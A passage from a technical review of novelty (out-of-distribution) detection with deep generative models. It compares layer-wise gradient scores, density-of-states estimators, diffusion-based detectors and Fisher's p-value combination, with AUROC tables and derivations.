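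The method performs poorly when the training set is varied. Its AUROC of 0.516 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA is hardly better than guessing, and its 0.300 on ImageNet32 against CelebA means it usually ranks CelebA images as less novel than ImageNet32 images. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector trained on such varied data should reject other natural photographs, since no clear boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32. That is reasonable for this pair, but it doesn't justify the CIFAR-10 result against CelebA, because CelebA consists of faces and none of CIFAR-10's ten classes is a person.

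Scoring inputs in groups of five raises the AUROC to 0.953 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.851 on ImageNet32 against CelebA. The typicality test stays below chance on the same pairs, at 0.474 and 0.429. These results apply only when all the inputs in a group are known to come from a single source, which a detector that screens inputs one by one can rarely assume.

On ImageNet32 against GTSRB, the layer-wise score reached 0.997 for single images, but combining the same norms through p-values gave only 0.448. This gap suggests that the 0.997 result depends on a few extreme layers, so it needs caution.

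For the diffusion models, computing the full bound on the likelihood takes 1,000 passes through the network, about a minute per image. Dauncey and colleagues used a single term of the bound, the log-probability of the clean image given a very slightly noisy copy. On single images, the layer-wise score had a mean AUROC of 0.726, against 0.704 for the typicality test, and each method did better on ten of the 20 pairs. The layer-wise score was far worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at 0.557 compared with 0.901. In tests with groups of five images, its average performance fell as they used terms with more noise.

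A third set of tests used a VAE whose samples had roughly the right colours but no coherent content. For single images, the layer-wise method's AUROCs ranged from 0.433 to 0.669 and the typicality test's from 0.345 to 0.648. Dauncey and colleagues conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model captures its data. But this VAE also had only 48 layers, and they suggest elsewhere that Glow does better than the diffusion model because it has more layers. Either the VAE's poor fit or its small number of layers could therefore explain these results.

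### Partly trained models

Montazeran and Köthe provide evidence against the first explanation. They applied the layer-wise algorithm to Glow models at ten checkpoints between epochs 1 and 150, and compared the results with those from the same models after 250 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Each test used 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

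| Test | Early checkpoint | AUROC at early checkpoint | AUROC after 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | epoch 10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN against CelebA | epoch 10 | 0.985 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | epoch 100 | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | epoch 100 | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 | epoch 100 | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet32 against SVHN | epoch 40 | 0.895 | 0.999 |
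| ImageNet32 against CelebA | epoch 40 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KMNIST against MNIST | epoch 30 | 0.472 | 0.466 |

A Glow model trained on SVHN for only ten epochs generates worse images than the fully trained model but detects unfamiliar ones better. Montazeran and Köthe infer that the score responds mainly to colours, textures and simple shapes, which a model learns early. More training can still improve detection, as it does with ImageNet32 as either the familiar or the unfamiliar dataset (third- and fourth-to-last pairs in the table).

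The practical value of early stopping is less certain. The early checkpoint varies between rows of their results, and they give no rule for choosing it without unfamiliar data. Choosing the wrong checkpoint could worsen detection by as much as the right one improves it.

The last ImageNet32 result also contradicts Dauncey and colleagues, who measured an AUROC of 0.300 on ImageNet32 against CelebA with the same kind of model and the same algorithm. Montazeran and Köthe appear to have fitted the normal distributions on the same test images they used as familiar samples. This would inflate their results slightly, but it can hardly explain the difference, because the fit involves only two numbers per layer. Their fully trained model also separated ImageNet32 from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9996, although both contain everyday photographs. A technical difference between the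 image files, such as how they were shrunk, would explain this better than their content. The effect of interpolation on CelebA shows that such differences can change an AUROC by more than 0.25. Until someone runs both versions on identical files, neither number for ImageNet32 against CelebA is reliable.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026), in *Energy Generative Modeling*, also use a gradient norm as a novelty score, but they take the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters. This input gradient has 3,072 entries for a 32×32 colour image, while the score vector of a Glow model has millions. The two are easy to confuse because their norms are equal in some simple cases, such as a Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and unit variance, where the score vector is $x - \theta$ and the input gradient is $-(x - \theta)$.

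The model in this study is an energy-based model, a network that assigns each image a single number, the energy $U_\theta(x)$, with

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -U_\theta(x) - \log Z_\theta$$

In energy-based models, the input gradient is much easier to compute than the score vector. The constant $Z_\theta$, which makes the density integrate to 1, is very hard to compute, but it doesn't depend on $x$, so the input gradient is $-\nabla_x U_\theta(x)$. The score vector has an extra term because $Z_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, and that term requires an average over the model's own samples.

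Wang and colleagues compared three novelty scores using an existing energy model trained on CIFAR-10: the energy, the norm of the input gradient, and the distance an image moves in 30 small steps towards lower energy. The unfamiliar data were SVHN and a set of texture photographs.

| Novelty score | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on textures |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.303 | 0.533 |
| Norm of the input gradient | 0.885 | 0.641 |
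| Distance moved in 30 steps | 0.218 | 0.301 |

The energy fails on SVHN as the likelihood does because it equals the negative log-likelihood up to a constant. The input gradient corrects this failure but separates textures only weakly. The third score is surprising because SVHN images start on steeper slopes than CIFAR-10 images but move less far. This would happen if they lay in narrow, steep-sided valleys of the energy, where a few steps reach the bottom.

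Wang and colleagues present these results as a diagnostic study of one model, not as a new detection method. The 0.885 on SVHN is close to the layer-wise method's 0.875 on Glow, but the models differ, so the figures don't show that the gradients are equally informative. Unlike the layer-wise score, the input gradient also depends on the colour system of the images.

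## Density-of-states tests: judging several statistics at once

The layer-wise gradient method fits a distribution to each layer's gradient norm on familiar images and measures how unusual a new image's norms are. It is an instance of the density of states estimator (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues published in 2020. DoSE takes any statistics that a trained model can compute from an input, fits a density to their values on the training data, and flags inputs whose values are rare. The log-likelihood can be one of these statistics, but even a high log-likelihood counts as familiar only if many training inputs have a similar value.

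### The borrowed term

In statistical physics, the density of states counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property, such as energy. For a property $T$ it is

$$g(t) = \int \delta(T(x) - t)\,dx$$

where the delta function selects the configurations with $T(x) = t$. Morningstar and colleagues use the term loosely. Their density of states also weights each configuration by its probability, so it is the distribution of the property over the data.

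For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions this distribution has an exact formula. Let the energy be the negative log-density, $u = \|x\|^2/2 + (d/2)\log 2\pi$. Then

$$p(u) = \frac{(2\pi)^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2)}\; e^{-u}\left(u - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi\right)^{d/2-1}$$

The factor $e^{-u}$ is the probability density at a single point with energy $u$, and the power at the end reflects how many such points there are. The power is zero at the origin, so a detector based on $p(u)$ rejects the point that is most familiar under the low-likelihood rule.

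Only some statistics reveal that the origin is an unusual draw from a high-dimensional Gaussian. Morningstar and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a 100-dimensional Gaussian and plotted four statistics: the distance from the origin, the negative log-likelihood, the first coordinate and the largest coordinate. The origin's first coordinate is 0, which is the most common value for that statistic, but a largest coordinate of 0 is very rare, because all 100 coordinates of a random draw are zero or below only about once in $10^{30}$ draws. DoSE uses several statistics because nobody knows in advance which one will reveal an unfamiliar input.

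### The procedure

1. Train a generative model, keeping a random part of the training set aside for validation. Morningstar and colleagues set aside 10%.
2. Compute the chosen statistics $T_1, \dots, T_D$ for every training input.
3. Fit a kernel density estimate (KDE) to the values of each statistic. This places a small Gaussian bump $\varphi$ of width $h_j$ on each training value and averages the bumps.
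4. For a new input, compute the same statistics, look up the density of each value and add the logarithms. With the sign reversed, so that higher means more novel, the novelty score is

$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{D} \log\left[\frac{1}{n h_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi\!\left(\frac{T_j(x)-T_j(x_i)}{h_j}\right)\right]$$

5. Compare the novelty scores of the training and validation inputs, which should have the same distribution.
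6. Decide what share of validation inputs to reject, and set the threshold there.

Adding log-densities treats the statistics as independent. A second version avoids this assumption by combining each input's statistics into one vector. It whitens the vectors (rotates and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance), then fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training vectors.

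Morningstar and colleagues use five statistics for a VAE:

- the cross-entropy between the encoder's distribution and the prior, $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z)]$
- the entropy of the encoder's distribution, $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z|x)]$
- the rate, which is the Kullback–Leibler term of the ELBO
- the distortion, here the decoder's expected log-likelihood $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x|z)]$
- the importance-weighted bound with 16 latent samples

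They estimate each statistic from 16 random latent vectors and derive the random seed from the input, so the same image always gets the same values. Glow has fewer statistics to choose from, and they use three: the log-probability of the latent vector, the volume term, and the sum of the two, which is the log-likelihood.

### Two terms that cancel

Suppose that on familiar data Glow's latent and volume terms, after centring and scaling, are independent standard normal variables. If an unfamiliar input has a latent term of +4 and a volume term of −4, their sum is 0, which is the average log-likelihood. The low-likelihood rule then classifies the input as ordinary, and the typicality test gives it the lowest possible novelty score.

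Both separate terms are far from their typical values. The log-density of a standard normal at 4 is $4^2/2 = 8$ nats below its peak, so the two log-densities together are 16 nats below their peaks. For a familiar input, this combined gap averages only 1 nat, half a nat per term, and is 16 or more in about one in nine million cases. The third statistic, the log-likelihood, is at the peak of its density and adds nothing to the gap.

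Inputs with equal likelihood lie on a diagonal line in the plane of the two terms. The low-likelihood rule rejects everything on one side of such a line, and the typicality test accepts only a diagonal strip. Both therefore accept an unfamiliar cluster that is shifted from the familiar one along the diagonal. DoSE can reject it because its accepted region is bounded on every side of the familiar cluster.

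The example also shows why the logarithm matters. The paper's main text multiplies the densities, which is the same as adding their logarithms, but a formula in its appendix adds the raw densities. Under that formula, the input at (+4, −4) would get 0.0003 from the two terms and 0.282 from the log-likelihood, a total of 0.282. A familiar input at (+1.5, +1.5) would get 0.289, although about one in ten familiar inputs lie at least that far out. The two scores are almost tied because one common value can make up for any number of rare ones. The sum of log-densities separates the inputs clearly, with a loss of 16 nats against 4.5. Adding raw densities would also make the result depend on the units of each statistic. The appendix formula is probably a slip, since the paper's numbered procedure and later experiments both use log-densities.

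### Statistics that are not independent

The independence assumption is false because of how the statistics are defined. Glow's log-likelihood is the sum of its other two statistics, so any two of the three determine the third. A VAE's rate is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, and the importance-weighted bound is usually close to the distortion minus the rate.

The KDE version therefore counts some evidence twice. With independent standard normal terms, the true joint log-density is 9 nats below its peak at both (+3, +3) and (+3, −3). The DoSE score falls 18 nats below its peak for the first input, because its log-likelihood is also unusual, but only 9 for the second. DoSE thus rates inputs with an unusual likelihood as more novel than equally rare inputs with a typical one.

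Including the redundant log-likelihood can also help. If the standardized latent and volume terms had a correlation of −0.9 on familiar data, an input 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both would look ordinary on each, losing 2.25 nats in total. But their sum, the log-likelihood, would have a standard deviation of only 0.45 on familiar data, so this input's sum of 3 would be 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, a loss of 22.5 nats. Without the log-likelihood, the KDE version would miss an input that breaks the usual trade-off between the two terms.

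The SVM handles such correlations directly, but exact dependence among the statistics creates a numerical problem. Whitening divides by the standard deviation along each principal axis, and for Glow's three statistics the third axis varies only by rounding error. Software without a safeguard would magnify that error until it was as large as the real differences. The SVM's good results suggest that this did little damage in practice.

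### A bound that cannot choose the statistics

Morningstar and colleagues also prove a bound to explain what a good detector needs. Let $p$ be the true distribution of the familiar data, $H[p]$ its entropy, and $q$ the density that the detector uses. An input is typical if $-\log q(x)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $H[p]$. For a single input $X$ drawn from $p$, the chance of falling outside this range satisfies

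$$P\big(|-\log q(X) - H[p]| \ge \varepsilon\big)\;\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]^2 + \mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(X)]$$

The proof uses only Markov's inequality, applied to $Y^2$, where $Y = -\log q(X) - H[p]$. This gives $P(|Y| \ge \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2 \le \mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ is the squared mean of $Y$ plus its variance. The mean of $Y$ is the cross-entropy of $p$ and $q$ minus the entropy of $p$, which is the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]$. The variance of $Y$ is the variance of $\log q(X)$, because $H[p]$ is a constant. For a batch of $s$ inputs, averaging divides the variance by $s$.

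The first term on the right measures bias and the second measures spread. Maximum-likelihood training reduces only the first. A perfect model of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian has no bias, but its log-likelihood still has a variance of 500. The bound then allows up to 20% of familiar inputs to fall more than 50 nats from the entropy, although the true figure is about 2.5%.

Computing the right-hand side for each candidate statistic and keeping the best fails in practice because it requires the entropy of the true distribution, which nobody knows. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels with 256 levels, the obvious limits on the entropy are 0 and 17,035 nats, which are too far apart to help. Morningstar and colleagues substituted the model's estimate of the entropy and found that several statistics got indistinguishable values, so they used all of them.

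Even if the entropy were known, two other problems would remain. A KDE gives a density over the values of a statistic, not over images, so its logarithm isn't on the same scale as the entropy of images. The bound also applies only to familiar inputs, so it limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that a statistic will detect unfamiliar data.

### Results on VAEs and Glow

Morningstar and colleagues trained five models on each dataset and ran every method on the same models. They used VAEs for the greyscale datasets and Glow for the colour ones. The entries are AUROCs.

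| Test | Raw likelihood | Typicality test | DoSE, KDE | DoSE, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| MNIST against mirrored MNIST | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.812 |
| Fashion-MNIST against upside-down Fashion-MNIST | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
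| CIFAR-10 against ImageNet32 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.914 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| CIFAR-10 against mirrored CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 against upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 | 0.523 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DoSE corrects the likelihood's best-known failure and loses little on the reverse test, where the likelihood already works. CelebA against CIFAR-10 is a real case of the (+4, −4) example. Nalisnick's group had found the typicality test weak on this pair and attributed this to a fundamental limitation of deep generative models. Morningstar and colleagues plotted the latent and volume terms separately and found that the CIFAR-10 images differ from the faces in a direction that leaves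 the sum of the terms almost unchanged. The SVM does better than the KDE here (0.949 to 0.861), perhaps because it can use the correlation between the terms.

Fashion-MNIST against MNIST was an easy test for these VAEs. Their plain likelihood scored 0.931, far above what other groups report for the same pair. The VAEs had only two latent dimensions and a flexible prior made of 200 Gaussians. With more latent dimensions, DoSE scored about the same, but the rival methods scored substantially lower.

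Every method fails on CIFAR-100 and on flipped CIFAR-10 photographs. A detector should arguably accept a mirrored car, since it is still a car. Failing to detect upside-down images is harder to justify, and DoSE's AUROC on them is only 0.533. Flipping an image keeps its colours, contrast and fine texture, which suggests that Glow's statistics respond mainly to such properties. Morningstar and colleagues inspected the images with the highest and lowest novelty scores on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and speculate that DoSE tends to flag images with strong colour contrast.

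Across all the tests by Morningstar and colleagues, both versions of DoSE had an average rank of 1.2, against 2.2 for the raw likelihood, 2.7 for the typicality test, 3.06 for WAIC and 4.19 for the background-model ratio. The raw likelihood came second because many of the tests were easy, such as those against random noise. The ratio's last place deserves little weight because its AUROC on every CIFAR-10 test is within 0.001 of the raw likelihood's, so its background model evidently contributed almost nothing. Morningstar and colleagues fixed the corruption rate at 15% without tuning it, and they concede that the ratio may suit other kinds of model better.

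### Memorised training data

DoSE compares the statistics of new inputs with those of training inputs, so it assumes that the model gives similar statistics to training inputs and new familiar inputs. A model that has memorised its training images gives them unusually high likelihoods, and a KDE fitted to those likelihoods will reject new familiar images along with the unfamiliar ones.

Morningstar and colleagues found that both their VAEs and their Glow models could memorise training images to an extreme degree unless they intervened. For Glow, they added a penalty on large weights, of strength 0.05 or 0.1. For VAEs, they first trained the decoder for one epoch on latent vectors drawn from the prior, then started the weight β of the KL term at 100 and halved it every three epochs, which keeps the encoder's distributions close to the prior early in training. With these changes, the calibration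 error between the DoSE values of the training images and those of the held-out 10% was typically around 1%.

These precautions weaken the paper's claim that DoSE applies trivially to any existing model. Someone who downloads a trained Glow cannot change how it was trained, and the model may well have memorised its training data. A simpler remedy is to fit the densities to held-out familiar images, as Dauncey and colleagues do for layer-wise gradient norms. This leaves fewer images for the fit, but each density is one-dimensional, so a few thousand values are enough.

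### Useless and misleading statistics

To measure how much useless statistics hurt detection, Morningstar and colleagues added some to the test of Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. They drew the values at random from the same standard normal distribution for both datasets. Adding 10,000 of these statistics lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and adding 300,000 lowered it by 0.04. They conclude that there may be no strong need to choose statistics carefully.

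That conclusion is too general, because the margin between these two datasets is very large. Each useless statistic adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 nats to an input's total, so 300,000 of them add noise with a standard deviation of 387 nats. The AUROC can stay near 0.96 with that much noise only if most MNIST images have totals many hundreds of nats below those of most Fashion-MNIST images.

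Five statistics can produce such a gap because, beyond the most extreme training value, a KDE's density falls as steeply as a single narrow bump. With about 54,000 training images, the default rule in SciPy, the software they used, makes each bump about 0.11 standard deviations wide. A statistic five standard deviations past the most extreme training value then lowers the log-density by nearly 1,000 nats, whereas under a true normal distribution, a value nine standard deviations from the mean would lower it by about 40.

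Useless statistics hide subtler shifts more easily. The (+4, −4) input's total log-density is about 15 nats lower than a typical familiar input's. Adding 1,000 useless statistics would reduce the chance of ranking it as more novel than a random familiar input from almost 1 to about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where DoSE starts with a chance of only 0.569, far fewer would hide the signal.

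The second experiment used misleading statistics, for which every unfamiliar input has the most typical value possible. About 80 of these lowered the AUROC by 0.01. The KDE version degraded noticeably at around 100 and the SVM at only about 20. DoSE fell below the rival methods at roughly 300. On average, a familiar input loses half a nat on each misleading statistic while an unfamiliar one loses nothing, so 30 such statistics would cancel the whole margin of the (+4, −4) input.

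DoSE can fail even with natural statistics. If the statistics are all 1,000 coordinates of a standard Gaussian, the sum of their log-densities is exactly the log-likelihood, so DoSE becomes the low-likelihood rule. It rates the origin as the most familiar point, because every coordinate has its most common value there. Adding log-densities works when DoSE uses three or five statistics, because they form a low-dimensional space, where regions of high density still have high probability, as they did for Bishop's 16 features.

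### Several statistics from one diffusion model

DoSE needs statistics that a model can supply, and diffusion models supply many, because the same network processes an image at every noise level. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil used this in a detector built on the input gradient. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine its length with the curvature of the log-density:

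$$T(x) = \frac{\|\nabla_x \log p(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)}$$

The numerator and denominator have the same average over the data. This follows from writing the second derivative as $\nabla^2 \log p = \nabla^2 p/p - (\nabla \log p)(\nabla \log p)^T$, because the first term averages to $\int \nabla^2 p\,dx$, which is zero for a smooth density that vanishes at infinity. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the ratio is $\|x\|^2/(d\sigma^2)$. In 1,000 dimensions it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.045. It is 0 at the origin, so it flags the point with the highest likelihood.

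The ratio can differ from 1 for individual familiar inputs even when the averages are equal. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that it need not equal 1 on non-Gaussian data, although in practice it stays consistent for familiar inputs. Barkley and colleagues therefore borrow the density-of-states step, fitting a KDE to the ratio's values on familiar images at two noise levels, one almost clean and one with about 95% of the signal left. The novelty score is the larger of the two negative log-densities. Taking the maximum lets an unusual ratio at either noise level flag an input, but it doesn't combine evidence from the two levels.

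For images, they used one diffusion model trained on CelebA in every test, so only the KDE depends on the familiar dataset. The next table compares their AUROCs with those of DoSE's SVM version on Glow and of MSMA, a 2020 method that combines input-gradient norms from several noise levels. The last column shows the result at the single best noise level for each pair of datasets, chosen with knowledge of the unfamiliar data that no real detector has.

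| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | DoSE on Glow | MSMA | SCOPED | SCOPED, best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.571 | 0.615 | 0.477 | 0.768 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
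| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.956 | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Average | | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.892 | 0.944 |

The newer method came five years after DoSE and has a lower average, but it was meant to reduce network evaluations rather than to set a record. The comparison is also loose, because Barkley and colleagues took the figures for DoSE and MSMA from earlier publications, and DoSE used a separate Glow for each familiar dataset. The last column shows how much the results depend on the noise level. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best single level would raise the AUROC from 0.814 to 0.964.

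Dividing one statistic by the other also has a drawback that DoSE avoids. If an input's squared gradient and curvature are both twice their usual size, their ratio is the same as for a familiar input, just as +4 and −4 cancel in Glow's likelihood. Fitting a KDE to each quantity separately would detect such an input, but Barkley and colleagues don't report that variant.

The method also separates recordings of simulated robots. On one set of control tasks, it reached perfect detection on every pair of tasks, including those with identical physics but different goals. On a second benchmark, detection was consistently weaker for two of the three robots when the model was trained on the most varied recordings, because those recordings mixed the behaviour of partly trained controllers with noisy exploration.

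### How much several statistics can reveal

A theorem shows that, for almost any single statistic, some distributions differ from the familiar one but give the statistic exactly the same distribution of values. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extend an earlier version of this result in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* by constructing two such distributions. They group the inputs that share a value of the statistic, split each group into two parts, and move probability from one part to the other. Each value's overall frequency doesn't change, so a test based on the statistic flags the altered data exactly as often as familiar data.

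Jaziri and colleagues take this as an argument for using several statistics. But their proof doesn't depend on the statistic being a single number. It also holds for a vector of five or fifty statistics, as long as more than one input shares the same vector, so adding statistics shrinks the blind spot without removing it. How much it shrinks is an empirical question.

The detector DISC adds noise to an image at several levels, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and compares the noisy version with the restored one in several ways. The measures include the squared pixel difference, a structural similarity index, a perceptual distance computed by a separate network, the stability of the diffusion model's internal features, and differences in texture and frequency. DISC combines them into one long vector per image and scores it with an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits the data at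 random and treats a point as more anomalous the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. This avoids adding up many log-densities, which would bring back the high-dimensional problem.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.826 over five kinds of altered or foreign images, against 0.753 for a diffusion model's reconstruction error alone. A Mahalanobis detector that uses a classifier trained on labels did slightly better, at 0.842. With ImageNet, DISC reached 0.740, while the best of the ten classifier-based detectors reached 0.653. On tabular data, combining squared error with a measure of whether the features keep their rank order raised the mean AUROC only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86.

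The extra statistics helped more with a different task, identifying which kind of shift an image came from. Jaziri and colleagues trained a small network on the vectors to do this, and on CIFAR-10 it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for reconstruction error alone. Joining the outputs of the ten classifier-based detectors reached 70.8%, so on this dataset the gain came from having several different measures rather than from the diffusion model. On ImageNet the joined detectors reached only 33.7%, compared with 62.0% for DISC.

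Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, use just two statistics, and they begin with a proof that reconstruction error can fail in the same direction as the likelihood. Let $V_p$ be the average squared error of the best possible denoiser for familiar data on that data, and $V_q$ the same for unfamiliar data. Applying the familiar-data denoiser to unfamiliar images gives an error of $V_q + M$, where $M \ge 0$ is the cost of using the wrong denoiser. The difference that a detector relies on is therefore

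$$\Delta = (V_q - V_p) + M$$

If familiar images have $V_p = 10$ and simple unfamiliar ones have $V_q = 4$ and $M = 3$, the unfamiliar images have an error of $4 + 3 = 7$, which is lower than 10 and makes them look more familiar. This would happen even with a perfectly trained denoiser if the unfamiliar images were easy enough to restore.

The second statistic measures how sensitive one of the network's internal layers is to small random changes in the noisy image. To choose the layer without unfamiliar data, Javid and colleagues rotate and flip familiar images and keep the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered images from the originals. They then express the reconstruction error and the sensitivity in standard deviations from their familiar averages, as $z_R$ and $z_J$, and combine them as $\gamma z_R + (1-\gamma) z_J$. They also set the weight $\gamma$ on familiar data.

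On the main benchmark of 12 dataset pairs, the combination improved the average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest rival. But a weighted sum, like Glow's likelihood, can miss novelty when its terms cancel. An image that is very easy to restore can have $z_R = -4$ and $z_J = +4$, and with equal weights it scores 0, the average for familiar images. According to the proof about reconstruction error, unfamiliar images that are easy to restore will have negative values of $z_R$ like this one. DoSE would count the unusually low error as evidence of novelty instead of letting it offset the other statistic.

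## Combining tests through p-values

DoSE can use statistics that are unusually high or unusually low for novel inputs. Bergamin and colleagues use only statistics that should be larger for more novel inputs, and they convert each one to a p-value. They combine two statistics, the typicality test's distance from the average log-likelihood and the diagonal version of the score statistic, which measures how sensitive an input's log-likelihood is to changes in the model's parameters. Both can be computed for any model with a differentiable likelihood, whereas DoSE's original statistics exist only for VAEs and flows.

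### Fisher's method

The p-value of a statistic is the probability that a familiar input gives a value at least as large. Bergamin and colleagues estimate it from familiar images held out of training. If an input's score statistic exceeds that of 2,880 out of 3,000 held-out images, its p-value is 0.04. This requires no bandwidth or assumed distribution, and it puts statistics with different units on the same 0-to-1 scale.

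For familiar inputs, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 4% of them fall in the top 4%, and so on. R. A. Fisher's method from 1925 uses this fact to combine $k$ p-values into one statistic:

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j$$

For a single p-value, $-2\ln p$ exceeds $c$ exactly when $p$ is below $e^{-c/2}$, which happens with probability $e^{-c/2}$. So $-2\ln p$ has a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. If the $k$ tests are independent, the sum of their $-2\ln p$ values has a chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. For two such tests, the combined p-value is $q(1-\ln q)$, where $q = p_1p_2$.

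Suppose an input has a p-value of 0.04 from the score statistic and 0.10 from the typicality test. Then $X^2 = 11.0$ and the combined p-value is 0.026, which is stronger evidence than either test gives alone. If the typicality p-value is 0.90 instead, $X^2$ falls to 6.6 and the combined p-value rises to 0.16. At a 5% threshold, the score statistic alone would flag this input, but the combination would not. Fisher's method gives both tests equal weight, so an uninformative test can weaken the evidence from an informative one.

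An input more extreme than every held-out image gets an estimated p-value of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A standard remedy is to count the new input among the held-out images, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/3,001 when there are 3,000 held-out images.

### Two examples in 1,000 dimensions

Bergamin and colleagues use a standard Gaussian to show that each test can detect inputs the other misses. In the Gaussian model with unknown mean, the score statistic of one input is its squared length, which averages 1,000 for familiar inputs in 1,000 dimensions.

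An input at the origin has a score statistic of 0, the lowest possible value, so its p-value is 1 and it passes that test. But its log-likelihood is about 22 standard deviations above the average, so the typicality test flags it. With 3,000 held-out images and the corrected p-value, Fisher's method combines the two p-values into one of 0.003.

We can construct the opposite case by drawing two inputs from the Gaussian and removing every minus sign. Their squared lengths don't change, so neither do their log-likelihoods, and the typicality test cannot detect them. The score statistic for the pair is the squared length of the sum of the two vectors. For familiar pairs, the products of matching coordinates cancel on average, so the statistic has a mean of 2,000, with a standard deviation of 89. For the positive pair, these products are all positive and add about 1,270, which raises the statistic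 to about 3,270, or 14 standard deviations above the familiar average.

The origin passes the score test only because Bergamin and colleagues treat small values as familiar. Its score statistic is 22 standard deviations below the average, so a two-sided test would flag it. For a single input in this model, the two-sided score test is equivalent to the typicality test, because both depend only on the squared length. The second example also needs at least two inputs, because a single all-positive input has an ordinary squared length and passes both tests, although only about one in $10^{301}$ familiar inputs has all positive coordinates.

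The example also raises a problem for the independence assumption. Bergamin and colleagues support it with a correlation of −0.014 between the two statistics on a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST. However, the correlation in the Gaussian model would also be close to zero, about 0.04, even though the score statistic of a single input determines its typicality score. With Fisher's method, a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar inputs would then flag about 2.6%. Better evidence for the assumption is that the histogram of $X^2$ for the same PixelCNN++ follows the chi-square curve with 4 degrees of freedom. Bergamin and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the p-values, which suits correlated tests, but it mostly did worse.

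### When the combination helps

The next table gives single-image AUROCs for the combination, each of its parts, and DoSE, which here sums the KDE log-densities of the same two statistics.

| Test | Model | Typicality test | Score statistic | Fisher's method | DoSE, same statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, with dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
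| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | PixelCNN++, without dropout | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Glow, Adam | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Hierarchical VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, own training | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
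| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | PixelCNN++, public checkpoint | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Glow, Adam | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Hierarchical VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |

Fisher's method beats the better of the two tests it combines in six of the ten rows, and it beats DoSE in eight. Its largest loss is on the Glow trained with RMSProp on Fashion-MNIST, where the typicality test is no better than guessing and lowers the combined result from 0.911 to 0.860.

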